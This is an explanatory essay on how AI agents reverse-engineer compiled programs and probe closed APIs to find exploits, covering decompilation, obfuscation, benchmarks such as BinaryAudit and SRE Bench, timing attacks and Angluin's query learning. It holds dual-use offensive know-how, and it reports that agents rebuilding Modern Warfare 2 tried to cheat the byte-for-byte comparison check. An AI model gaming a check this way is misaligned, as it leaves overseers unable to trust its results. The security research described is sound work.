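# Finding exploits without source code: what AI can do, and what it costs in compute and effort

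## What does an attacker have to work with when the source code is missing?

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its security rules forbid, and an exploit is a working input or procedure that uses one. Criminals and spies look for vulnerabilities to break in, and security researchers look for them so that the software's maker can fix them first. For decades this was slow manual work with some help from automated tools, but since 2024 systems built on large language models have taken over more and more of it. *SoK*, a review of the published evidence by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), concluded that by November 2026 such systems had found and confirmed vulnerabilities in real software with no human intervention, and that roughly nine in ten of the best systems' reports were correct.

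Their scale rates a discovery the same way whether the system examined "a codebase, binary, or running service". These give an attacker very different starting points. Anyone can download the Linux kernel's source code, the text that its programmers wrote. Microsoft distributes Windows as a compiled program, without the source code. The software behind a bank's website stays on the bank's servers.

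### Three levels of access

With source access, often called "white-box" access, the attacker can read the code as its programmers wrote it. With binary-only access, the attacker has no source but can read, run and debug the compiled program (the "binary") on a private machine. With query-only access, the attacker can only send requests to a running service and read the answers. Studies use "black-box" for both binary-only and query-only access, which is unfortunate because only an attacker with the binary has the program's instructions.

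A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a shop runs a loyalty scheme, and this function, written in the programming language C, does the sums when a customer spends points:

```c
/* Spend loyalty points. Returns the new balance,
   or -1 if the customer has too few. */
int spend_points(int balance, int points)
{
    if (points > balance) {
        return -1;
    }
    balance = balance - points;
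    return balance;
}
```

A reader with the source code can see at a glance what the function is for, what the two numbers represent, and what a return value of -1 means. The mistake is also visible. The function never checks that `points` is positive, so a customer who "spends" -100 points gains 100.

A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Koller and Schmidt (2026) explain in *REFORGE* that each stage of this translation discards information that people need but the processor does not. Machine code contains no comments, variable names or declared types. Software makers usually also remove the function names that a compiler can leave in the file for debugging, which produces a stripped binary.

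To read such a file, an analyst uses a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into approximate, readable code. Programmers built the earliest decompilers in the 1960s, to move software from one kind of computer to another, according to Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*. One of today's standard tools, Ghidra, has been free and open since 2019. For the loyalty function, a decompiler would print something close to this:

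```c
int FUN_00101139(int param_1, int param_2)
{
  int iVar1;

  iVar1 = -1;
  if (param_2 <= param_1) {
    iVar1 = param_1 - param_2;
  }
  return iVar1;
}
```

The decompiled code still contains the arithmetic and the comparison, and the check for negative numbers is still missing. The decompiler can also infer from the type of comparison that negative input is possible, because processors use different instructions to compare numbers that may be negative. But the code no longer shows what the numbers mean. `FUN_00101139` only records the address where the function begins, and the decompiler made up the other names by counting. This matters because subtracting a negative number is a flaw only if the number counts points. If the two parameters were temperatures, the same instructions might be correct. The analyst has to work out the meaning from context, such as which other functions call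 this one or which error message the program prints when the answer is -1.

Real programs lose more information than this toy example. Loops and conditions become jumps between instructions, and a data structure such as a customer record may show up only as a series of distances in memory, as Shimane and colleagues describe. Compilers also make code faster by rearranging it, copying short functions into the places that call them, and deleting code that can never run. Koller and Schmidt measured the effect by compiling 15 small C programs at four levels of optimization. They had 220 functions to evaluate at the lowest level and 132 at the highest. Because they wrote the programs for this purpose, the 40% drop illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the rate for commercial software. Still, a function as short as `spend_points` would be among the first to be merged into its caller. No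 decompiler can undo these changes with certainty, because many different source texts compile to the same machine code.

A remote caller has even less to work with. The shop's phone app communicates with the server through an API, the set of requests a program accepts from other programs, with rules for their form and order. The caller asks to spend 30 points and gets back a balance of 70, then asks to spend 500 and gets an error. The caller can probably guess from these responses that customers can't spend more points than they have. But the caller can't see whether another part of the server rejects negative numbers before the function runs, and can only find out by sending one.

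In this case trying works well, because one request for minus 100 points shows whether the flaw exists, probably sooner than a decompiler would. But if the flaw were a leftover from testing that granted free points to any request carrying one particular eight-byte code, the comparison with that code would often be easy to see in the binary. A remote caller without the binary would have to find the code among 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, about 18 quintillion, which could take 585 million years at a thousand requests a second.

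### Recovering, finding, proving

At any level of access, an attacker has to work out how the software behaves, find a flaw in that behavior, and prove that the flaw is real. Attackers go back and forth between these steps, but the level of access affects each one differently.

| | Recover the behavior | Find a flaw | Prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source access | Mostly a matter of reading | Many tools help | Needs a running copy |
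| Binary-only access | Much harder | Somewhat harder | Little or no harder |
| Query-only access | Hardest, and never complete | Limited to what requests can reach and answers show | Easy for some flaws, very hard for others |

With a binary, most of the extra work goes into recovering what the source code would have shown. Finding the flaw is also harder, partly because there are fewer tools. In *Introducing VulHunt*, Evangelista, Thomas and Matrosov (2026) point out that the widely used scanner CodeQL works only on source code and that few comparable tools exist for binaries. Their company, Binarly, sells one. Proving that the flaw can be exploited is hardly any harder, because the attacker can run the program, pause it and inspect its memory, and the binary is what the victims run. Some exploits also depend on memory addresses that the source code alone doesn't determine.

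How easily a remote attacker can prove a flaw exists depends on the kind of flaw. An attacker who manages to read another customer's orders has proved the flaw by doing so. A memory-handling bug is harder to confirm, because the attacker cannot see the program's memory and may learn only that the connection dropped. Probing a live service is also easier to detect than analyzing a binary on one's own machine. The operator may log every probe and can slow or block the attacker.

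Reported vulnerabilities need proof because a scanner or a language model can produce plausible reports far faster than anyone can check them. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports confirmed ranged from about 5% at the open-source project curl in 2025 to 97% at another, wolfSSL. A validated finding is a reported vulnerability that a working test or an independent check has shown to be real. Counts of unvalidated reports are a poor measure of what an attacker could do.

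All of this work depends on feedback signals, such as a crash, an error message or a changed response, that tell the attacker whether a guess was right. During recovery, they confirm or refute an idea of what a function does. During the search, they point to inputs that deserve a closer look, and at the end, a repeatable effect proves that the exploit works. Fuzzing, the most successful automated technique before language models, relies almost entirely on such signals. A fuzzer feeds a program very many generated inputs and watches for crashes, so it needs no understanding of the code. Source code still helps, because a tester who has it can compile extra checks into the program that report memory errors as soon as they occur. Without these checks, many such errors go unnoticed.

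An attacker can sometimes succeed knowing only whether each attempt crashed the service. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) describes an automated attack that used this one bit of feedback per attempt, without the source or the binary. It took complete control of one web server in fewer than 4,000 requests. The attack required a particular kind of memory flaw and a service that restarted after every crash, since otherwise the first crash would end the attack.

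### Agents and their budgets

An AI system that looks for exploits without source code today is usually an agent, which is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reads the results and chooses its next step. The same model can work on a binary or a running service with different tools. For a binary, it might use a decompiler and a debugger. If it has access only to the service, it might have little more than a program that sends requests and records the responses.

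Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers commonly charge by the token. The inference budget is the number of tokens, or the amount of time or money, that an agent may use on a task, excluding what its developer spent on training. Without source code, the agent uses some of this budget before it can properly start looking for flaws. It must read decompiled code that comes without explanation, or send many requests to learn something it could have read in one line of source. A larger budget allows more reading, more guesses and more fresh starts, but the extra guesses help only if the agent gets feedback that distinguishes good guesses from bad ones.

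### Attackers without source before language models

Missing source code has not kept attackers out of closed products. The clearest evidence is zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about and that attackers can use before a fix exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, 39 of them in operating systems. Microsoft, which does not publish the source code of Windows, accounted for 25 of the 90, more than Google, Apple and Cisco combined, according to SecurityWeek's article on the count, *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* (2026).

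These numbers don't show how anyone found the flaws, and some attackers may have had the source code. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which intruders stole intellectual property, potentially including source code, from technology companies. They warn that such material could help the intruders discover new vulnerabilities, which may make source code worth stealing even for attackers who can work without it.

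Automated systems also worked without source code, years before language models were useful for this. In 2013 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament for fully automated systems. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) explained that the agency wanted automation because manual analysis often took skilled people weeks or months. The systems would have to attack and defend "compiled test software", with no human help allowed in the final.

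The organizers made sure that competitors couldn't prepare answers in advance. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), the programs did not run on any known operating system or use any known communication protocol, so each system had to work out from the binary what kind of input a program expected. DARPA planned to release source code for the qualifying round's programs only after that round. A suitable crash was enough proof in the qualifying round, but in the final a system had to show control by either making a rival's copy of the program jump to an address agreed with the referee software, with a second agreed value in one of the processor's registers, or reading a secret value from that copy's memory.

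DARPA (2016) reported that seven systems met in the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, and that Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. Within a single day, the systems found, proved and patched flaws in software that nobody had analyzed before. But Mike Walker, who ran the program, said in the U.S. Department of Defense's news story *Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity* that the machines worked only on a very simple research operating system and used a huge amount of computing power on small example services whose bugs were less complex than real ones.

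DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved to real-world software and brought in language models, but it also gave contestants the source code. *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, counted that as a gain in realism, which it was for open-source software. But it meant that the best-known public contest of the language-model era did not test whether systems could start from the binary, as the 2016 machines had to. Exploits have long been known to be possible without source code. It is still unclear how much compute and effort an AI system needs to find them, and how large a program, or how much of a remote service, it can work through before its budget runs out.

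## How does an AI recover what a compiled program does?

An agent that has only the binary must work out what the program does before it can look for flaws. Analysts call this work reverse engineering, and by autumn 2026 many people were handing it to coding agents. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project that connects such agents to Ghidra and similar tools. The project had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like or want to find again.

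### From bytes to an explanation

Some programs are packed, meaning their maker has compressed or encrypted the machine code and added a small loader that restores it when the program runs. An analyst has to undo the packing before reading the code. Gen Digital's *Building a last-resort unpacker with AI* (2026) explains that standard tools help with familiar packers, but custom protection can make the work slow and manual. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes a hard case, a family of malicious programs whose code is decrypted only while it runs, under several layers of encryption with keys elsewhere in the binary. Bukhteyev used generative AI for work that would otherwise have taken days. Easier cases take minutes. In *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer*, Zeltser reports that an AI assistant needed about eight minutes and some 30 tool calls to open a layered Windows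 file and identify it as a program that records keystrokes and takes screenshots.

Conventional tools do the next two steps. A disassembler translates each numeric instruction into a short line of text that means, for example, "compare these two values" or "jump to this address". This is mostly mechanical. A decompiler then rebuilds functions, loops and conditions, which is harder, and the results vary with the programming language. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026), Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50 MB web server written in Go and still returned incorrect output. The commercial tool IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code.

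The language model works mostly on the decompiler's output. It reads a function together with the text messages the function uses and the other functions it calls, then proposes names, data types and a purpose. For `FUN_00101139`, the decompiled loyalty-points function, it might find that a caller prints "not enough points" whenever the result is -1. It can then rename the function `spend_points`, which makes the callers easier to understand.

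Even a mid-sized program can have thousands of functions, so an agent rarely reads the whole program this way and instead looks for parts worth reading. Grabowski and colleagues planted a backdoor (a hidden way in) in the web server lighttpd, and Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. The agent first searched the files for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the operating-system functions that each file uses and noticed that one library could run system commands. It traced that ability to a single function, decompiled it, and saw that the function ran whatever command a visitor put in an undocumented part of a web request. It then confirmed that the main program called the function. The agent was somewhat lucky that the library still contained the function's name, `li_check_debug_header`, which revealed much about its purpose.

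### A plausible reading can be wrong

Everything the model proposes at this stage is a guess, and language models are very good at writing code that looks like what a programmer would have written. That is a problem for anyone looking for flaws, because what a programmer would normally have written is correct code. Suppose a model reconstructs the loyalty function like this:

```c
int spend_points(int balance, int points)
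{
    if (points <= 0 || points > balance) {
        return -1;
    }
    return balance - points;
}
```

This version behaves like the binary whenever a customer spends a positive number of points. But it rejects negative numbers, which the binary accepts, so the flaw has disappeared. An analyst who searched this reconstruction would conclude that the function is safe. If a model instead left out a check that the binary contains, the analyst would report a flaw that doesn't exist. A few tests with ordinary values would catch neither mistake. Someone has to try unusual values on the original program, or compare the reconstruction with the original instructions.

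Both kinds of mistake turned up in BinaryAudit, the benchmark that Grabowski and colleagues built from such planted backdoors. They gave agents compiled network programs and free reverse-engineering tools, and asked them to locate any malicious function. In dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, they added seven lines that ran any command in a certain type of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran a command. It then dismissed the function based on its knowledge that dnsmasq also runs scripts for legitimate reasons, without checking where the command came from.

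Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake, reporting that attackers could run commands through a server setting that the source code only ever uses as a number. On clean files, models raised false alarms like this 28% of the time. Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate in the original test, at 49%, although a skilled human could have spotted the backdoors relatively easily.

Those results date from February 2026 and are now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, later grew to 26 models, but the best score never rose above 49%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% of the backdoors without raising any false alarms. The newest OpenAI model on the leaderboard is GPT-5.4, several generations behind the models of late 2026.

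### Comparing the copy with the original

One way to test a reconstruction is to compile it and compare the result with the original. The security company Intezer did this in November 2026, in a project described in Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*. Its AI agents rebuilt source code for the chat program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor attributed to the hacking group Turla. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the team to add a text-completion feature.

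Slack was in one respect an easier target than a stripped binary. Its client code was minified, which typically means that a tool has shortened the names and removed the spacing, and this destroys less information than compilation does. But the client contains more than 500,000 functions, most of them from third-party libraries that the agents had to identify and set aside. The agents also had to build a stand-in for Slack's server, which nobody outside the company can download. The rebuilt Finder still has gaps, for example in how it handles files stored online.

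Intezer rated TinyTurla the hardest of the three, and it is the one with detailed numbers. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, which compiled to a file with 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original. BinDiff, which compares the structure of two binaries, matched 1,034 of the original's functions to functions in the copy and rated the two files 92.8% similar.

That is an impressive result, but Intezer's researchers themselves called it "a statement about shape". BinDiff mostly compares how functions call each other and how the code branches inside them. If two versions of a large program differed only in whether `spend_points` rejects negative numbers, they would get a nearly perfect score even though one of them had an exploitable flaw. The score may also overstate what the agents achieved. There were 3,100 lines for 1,072 functions, or fewer than three lines per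 function, so many of the functions probably came from the compiler's standard library. Those would match regardless of how well the agents had understood the rest.

Intezer's system therefore checked behavior separately, by comparing each rebuilt function with the original in a readable translation of the machine code. This comparison could reveal a missing or added condition. It is better evidence than the similarity score, but it doesn't prove that the two programs behave identically.

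Hobbyists who rebuild old video games use a stricter test. In what they call matching decompilation, the source code must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original game. This usually requires the original developers' compiler, according to the community's definition in *Le site « decomp.dev » dédié à la rétro-ingénierie des jeux*. The test gives an agent almost ideal feedback. The agent writes a candidate for one function, compiles it, sees which instructions differ, and tries again until none do. An extra check for negative numbers would show up as extra instructions.

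The method used to take years of volunteer work for many games. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* describes how that changed during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already seemed familiar with the community's tools, but their code needed a lot of cleanup and cost more than it was worth. Later models, especially OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were cheaper to run, stayed on task longer and were much better at trying variations until the code matched. In October the developer Luke Street decided to close decomp.dev, the site that tracked these projects. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* quotes Street's complaint that the site's progress meters had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game".

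The games also show two limits of automatic comparison. First, an agent may try to cheat the test instead of doing the task, so a check is only useful if the agent can't tamper with it. Tom's Hardware reports that agents rebuilding the game *Modern Warfare 2* tried to cheat the byte-for-byte comparison until the project's author, Maurice Heumann, adapted.

The second limit is that a perfect match proves what the code does but not what it is for. Compilers discard names, so a reconstruction that called the loyalty function `seats_left` and its inputs `capacity` and `booked` would still match the original instructions, but it would lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion about negative numbers. People can even produce a working copy with hardly any understanding of the code. GamesRadar+ describes tools that skip the reconstruction and automatically translate a game's machine code into a form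 that runs on modern computers. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* reports Street's objection that people now publish such copies as "decompilations" without knowing how the code works.

Correctly understanding a few functions may be enough for an attacker, who seldom needs to rebuild the whole program. The attacker can test an interpretation of those functions by running the original binary with chosen inputs. The hard part is finding the functions and interpreting them correctly.

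### What makes recovery fail

Measuring this is hard because a model may recognize a public program instead of analyzing it. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had experts spend more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, and kept them private. The programs average about 17,000 lines of code and include games, file compressors, network programs, harmless imitations of malware, and firmware, the built-in software of a device. The team compiled them into 262 different binaries and set six automatically graded tasks for each. The tasks test whether an agent understands the program, and don't cover finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits.

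One experiment showed how much it can help an agent to recognize the program. The agents received a file compressor and had to write the missing decompressor. When the compressor was a public one with about 200 changed lines, both GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 succeeded on all eight builds, in about ten minutes and for $2 to $3 each. On a private compressor of realistic size, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on seven builds and GPT-5.5 on three, and each attempt took about an hour and a half and cost $24 to $31. But both models solved every build of a private compressor with only 1,100 lines, so a target has to be both large and unfamiliar to be hard.

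RevEng.AI, which sells AI models for binary analysis, claimed in September 2026 that its models recovered source code with 94% accuracy, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Fable model and 45% for GPT-5.5. The company measured this on HumanEval, a public collection of short programming exercises, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would handle large, unfamiliar programs.

On the full set of private binaries, results differed widely between models. In the public test, which limited each run to 500 steps and six hours, Claude Fable 5.1 completed all six tasks on 27% of the binaries where it produced a gradable result, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 31%. GPT-6 Astra reached 82%, but it had gradable results for only 181 of the 262 binaries, largely because it often refused the work on safety grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their models internally, with no budget cap and without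 the safeguards that led to refusals. In those runs, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the binaries on a single try, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1%.

Better tools don't explain these differences. Every agent in the public test had the same toolkit, and nearly every run used disassembly and decompilation, even among low-scoring models, according to the benchmark's leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026).

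#### Missing names and optimized code

Human analysts usually find optimized code much harder to follow, but optimization barely changed the scores of the four strongest models in the public test. Weaker models lost 17% to 41% of their score.

Removing the names of functions and variables lowered scores more. The four weakest models lost 50% to 71% of their score, while GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models lost 10% to 15% and GPT-6 Astra lost nothing. Spence and colleagues infer that weaker models rely on names where stronger ones can follow the program's instructions. An early version of one of their test programs still contained the internal name of a behavior that agents were supposed to discover, and an agent found what triggered it by searching the file for readable text.

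#### Obfuscation

Compilers make code hard to read by accident. Obfuscation does it on purpose, by changing how a program looks without changing what it does. After some standard transformations, the loyalty function might decompile to this:

```c
int FUN_00101139(int param_1, int param_2)
{
  int iVar1 = -1;
  int iVar2 = 0x5a21;

  while (true) {
    switch (iVar2) {
    case 0x13f7:
      iVar1 = param_1 + ~param_2 + 1;
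      iVar2 = 0x7c0e;
      break;
    case 0x2b90:
      iVar1 = param_1 * 3 - 7;
      iVar2 = 0x13f7;
      break;
    case 0x5a21:
      iVar2 = (param_2 <= param_1) ? 0x13f7 : 0x7c0e;
      break;
    case 0x7c0e:
      return iVar1;
    }
  }
}
```

The function still does the same thing. A numbered list of fragments has replaced the simple condition, and `iVar2` determines which fragment runs next. The expression `param_1 + ~param_2 + 1` is equivalent to `param_1 - param_2`. The fragment with the multiplication never runs and only serves to slow the reader down. A patient reader can untangle one such function, but a protected program may contain thousands.

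*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, a benchmark paper from April 2026, measured how well models untangle code of this kind. It applied combinations of six transformations to 2,092 short C and C++ programs, producing about two million obfuscated versions. At the heaviest level of obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% for preserving the original meaning, compared with 58.3% for a model trained specifically for deobfuscation and 54.6% for a general binary-analysis model. The score estimates how close two pieces of code are in meaning, so it doesn't show that 62.9% of the functions were correct. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and had to clean up decompiled text without being able to run the program, as an agent could.

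Spence and colleagues tested newer models against much tougher protection. Their software keeps a program encrypted and, in some versions, decrypts each part only when it is about to run. It also mixes signs of tampering into the decryption keys, so if an analyst attaches a debugger, the program gets a wrong key and fails somewhere in the scrambled code. The failure doesn't show which defense caused it, so an agent lacks the feedback it would normally use to correct itself.

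In the public test, protection cut the average number of tasks solved, out of six, from 4.69 to 2.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.33 to 0.32 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only a tenth of a task. All the other models averaged 0.33 or less with protection. The cost per solved task rose to about one and a half times as much for GPT-6 Astra and more than tripled for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The drop was smaller in the internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 64% of the unprotected binaries and between 44% and 50% of the protected ones, depending on the type of protection. The two tests used different agent software and different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the steep drop in the public test probably came partly from its limits on steps and time, or from the models' safeguards, and its figures probably overstate how well obfuscation protects against an attacker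 with more time and resources.

The team also tried adding notices that asked AI systems not to reverse-engineer the program, but this failed completely. Capable agents recognized within one step that the notices did nothing, and in one case a notice helped an agent find the protected code.

#### Very large programs and unusual hardware

Nobody has yet run an equally careful test on very large programs. The programs Spence and colleagues used are many times larger than earlier private test programs, but commercial products can have millions of lines. Larger programs take more work to analyze, and they also make it harder for agents to choose where to look. In BinaryAudit, agents often decompiled functions almost at random, or spent their entire working memory on harmless library code while the backdoor was elsewhere in the file. The Slack rebuild suggests that newer agents can handle a huge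 program when most of it is libraries they can identify, but a program with half a million unfamiliar functions would be harder.

Unusual hardware has been less of an obstacle than one might expect. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* found that ordinary language models did better on code for the x86 processors common in desktop computers than on code for other chips, but that reasoning models mostly closed this gap. Spence and colleagues invented a secure microcontroller with its own encrypted startup process and cryptography, and GPT-6 Astra took full control of it in every internal attempt. But the test used only three firmware programs, and the agents could experiment on an emulator, a software imitation of the chip that accepted up to 5,000 commands per session. Someone with a real device may have to build an emulator first or work without one.

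#### Knowing which answer is right

Even the best agents sometimes reconstruct a program incorrectly, and it helps a great deal if they can detect the error. In the internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved the compressors in 94% of its attempts but the games in only about one in eight. Feedback may explain part of the difference. An agent that writes a decompressor can compress a file of its own and check whether the decompressor restores it. The games contained hidden behaviors that produced no message, sound or change on the screen, so an agent that found one by playing would see nothing to confirm it.

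GPT-6 Astra fully solved 99.2% of the 262 binaries in at least one of four attempts, but on 69 of them it produced both correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers could tell which were correct because they had a private grader, which an analyst of real software does not have. Someone looking for exploits can partly check a solution by trying the exploit on the binary, since an exploit based on a wrong reading will usually fail. This check would have exposed Gemini's imaginary backdoor, but not the real one in dnsmasq, because nobody tries to exploit a function that an agent has dismissed as harmless.

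## How does an AI work out an API that it can only query?

An agent that can only query an API has no server code to decompile, so it must infer the server's rules from its responses. Security researchers call this protocol inference. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, groups protocol inference with binary analysis as work in which an agent has to make up for missing structure.

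### What a closed server gives away

Operators often publish documentation that explains part of how their API works. If the shop with the loyalty scheme wants other companies to connect their tills to it, for example, it needs to list the requests, their fields and the possible errors. Because documentation describes what the server is supposed to do, it can also help an agent find flaws. If it says that the number of points must be positive, the agent can send a negative number and see whether the server rejects it. If the server accepts it, either the documentation is out of date or the server has a bug. An agent can find such contradictions without knowing how the code works, but only for rules that are written in the documentation.

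An attacker may learn more from the client program. The shop's phone app contains the code that forms every request it sends, and anyone can download it. An attacker with query-only access to the server therefore often has binary-only access to the app, and can decompile it. The app may contain requests that the documentation omits, such as one meant for the shop's staff. The decompiled code also shows which checks the app makes before it sends a request. For example, the app may refuse to send a negative number of points. The programmers evidently thought of that problem, but if they put the check only in the app, anyone who writes their own requests can bypass it.

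Attackers can also run the app on their own phones and record its traffic. The recording shows the usual order of requests and how values from one response reappear in later requests, such as a session code that the server issues at login. It covers only the features used during the recording.

Error messages show how far a request got. "Points must be a whole number" means the server parsed the request and rejected one field. "Not enough points" means the request passed that check but failed when the server compared the points with the balance. Some operators return the same vague error for every failure, which hides this information but also makes the API harder for honest developers to use.

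Even when error messages are vague, the time a server takes to answer can reveal information. If the server checks the secret eight-byte code for free points from the first section one byte at a time, and stops at the first wrong byte, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is correct. An attacker can therefore find the first byte, then the second, and so on. Each byte has 256 possible values, so 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses are enough, instead of up to 2<sup>64</sup>. In practice the attacker has to repeat each guess many times, because network delays vary far more than this small difference. Programmers can prevent the attack by using a comparison that always takes the same time. The 2014 attack by Bittau and colleagues also guessed secrets byte by byte, using crashes as the signal, which is partly why it needed so few requests.

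Intezer's agents combined several of these sources to build their stand-in for Slack's server. Help Net Security reports that they based it on SQLite, a small free database, and that they used Slack's documentation and inspected the real app's network traffic to guide the work. Intezer did not publish how long this took or what it cost.

The project shows that agents can learn the form and order of a large commercial API's requests without seeing the server. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn the rules an attacker would want to break. For example, the real Slack has to stop one company's staff from reading another company's messages. A single-user stand-in for the server could work just as well with the client without that check, and it wouldn't share the real server's flaws.

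### Testing a guess

From these sources, the agent builds up a provisional description of the requests, their fields and the conditions for each answer, then uses further requests to test it. For the loyalty scheme, the first few might go like this:

| Request | Answer | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 30 points | New balance: 70 | The account held 100 points |
| Spend 500 points | Error: not enough points | The server compares the number with the balance |
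| Spend "ten" points | Error: points must be a whole number | The server checks the type of the field |
| Spend 0 points | New balance: 70 | The server doesn't insist on a positive number |
| Spend -1 points | New balance: 71 | Negative numbers add points |

The fourth request, to spend zero points, tests whether the server requires a positive number or only rejects numbers that are too large. Spending another 20 points would have taught the agent almost nothing, because nearly any theory of how the server works predicts a balance of 50. A good tester looks for requests where the remaining theories predict different answers.

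The loop is harder to run on a real service because requests can change the service's state. The first purchase left 70 points in the account, so the agent needs a new account to repeat the experiment under the same conditions. Other customers may change shared data between two requests, and some actions can't be undone. If the agent forgets what it has changed, it may mistake its own side effects for rules of the API.

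### Angluin's two kinds of query

Computer scientists worked out the theory of this kind of learning long before language models. The best-known result, by Dana Angluin, is about finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states and move between them according to the input. A turnstile, for example, unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again after a push.

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a learner who can ask two kinds of question about an unknown machine. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence of inputs and finds out whether the machine accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, which is a sequence accepted by either the model or the machine but not both.

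Suppose the loyalty server has three commands (log in, spend one point, log out) and allows three spends per login. The learner finds that "spend" fails on its own but succeeds after "log in". The same command got two different answers, so the server must have been in two different states. After "log in, log out", "spend" fails again, so the server seems to have returned to its starting state. After "log in, spend", a second "spend" also succeeds, so spending seems to leave the state unchanged. The learner proposes a model with two states, logged out and logged in.

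"Log in" followed by four purchases is a counterexample to the model. The model predicts that the fourth purchase will succeed, but the server rejects it. By testing parts of this sequence, the learner discovers that the server counts purchases, and adds states to the model to track the count.

Angluin proved that this method always finds the correct machine in time polynomial in *n* and *m*, where *n* is the number of states in the smallest correct model and *m* is the length of the longest counterexample (restated in Angluin, 1988, *Queries and Concept Learning*). "Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of these numbers, whereas the number of possible input sequences multiplies with every added step. Every counterexample reveals at least one state that the model lacked, so *n* equivalence queries are enough.

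Anyone can make membership queries to a remote server by sending it a sequence of requests and looking at the response. Equivalence queries are the problem for an attacker, because nobody will check the attacker's complete model and point out a mistake. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, membership queries alone can never identify the machine, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers.

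Angluin (1988) discusses testing the model on random inputs as a practical substitute. If the model is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of inputs, the chance that *q* independent random tests all miss the error is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*q*</sup>. For an error rate of 1%, 459 tests bring that chance below 1%.

This guarantee holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and attackers care most about inputs that ordinary users never send. For example, an agent that tested its model on thousands of typical purchases could find no errors even if the model was wrong about every negative number.

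### When the right input is one in a million

Suppose a server accepts ten commands and has a hidden feature that opens only after one particular sequence of six. There are a million possible sequences (10<sup>6</sup>). If every wrong sequence gets the same ordinary answer, a remote attacker may have to try them all, which takes about 28 hours at ten sequences a second. If the limit is ten commands a second and each attempt has to start from the beginning, it takes almost a week. Someone with the source code can read the sequence there. With a secret sequence of twelve commands, trying every possibility at ten sequences a second would take more than 3,000 years.

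No algorithm can avoid this, as Angluin (1988) proved for a secret string of *n* binary digits. The proof uses an opponent who hasn't yet chosen the secret, and who answers "no" to each guess and crosses that string off a list of all the possible strings. As long as two strings remain, the learner can't know which is the secret. Each guess removes at most one string, so the learner may need 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 guesses. For a sequence of six commands, each chosen from ten, the same argument gives 999,999 guesses.

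The machine in this proof needs only *n* + 2 states, so even a small, simple program can be very hard to learn from outside. A proper equivalence query would make it easy, because the learner could propose a server with no hidden feature and receive the secret sequence as the counterexample. Angluin's efficient method depends on someone supplying such counterexamples.

Partial feedback would help almost as much. If the server's response changed visibly after each correct command, the attacker could find the commands one at a time, in at most 6 × 10 = 60 tries instead of a million. Without such a signal, a larger inference budget doesn't help much, because the server's speed limits how fast the attacker can guess, and a simple script can send the guesses as well as any language model.

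### Knowing what programmers usually do

The calculation above treats every sequence as equally likely, but programmers don't choose commands at random. A language model has learned from the documentation and code of many APIs, so it can try the most likely designs first. If the right sequence is among its first hundred guesses, the search takes ten seconds instead of 28 hours. More commonly, the model fills gaps in the documentation. If an API has requests to create, read and change an order, it probably also has one to cancel an order, and the model can check with a single request.

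The same knowledge can make a model miss a flaw. Most loyalty schemes reject negative numbers, so a model may include that rule in its description of the server without testing it. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake with the dnsmasq backdoor. Wrongly guessing that a request exists does little harm because the server returns an error message, but a model that wrongly decides a rule isn't worth testing gets no such correction.

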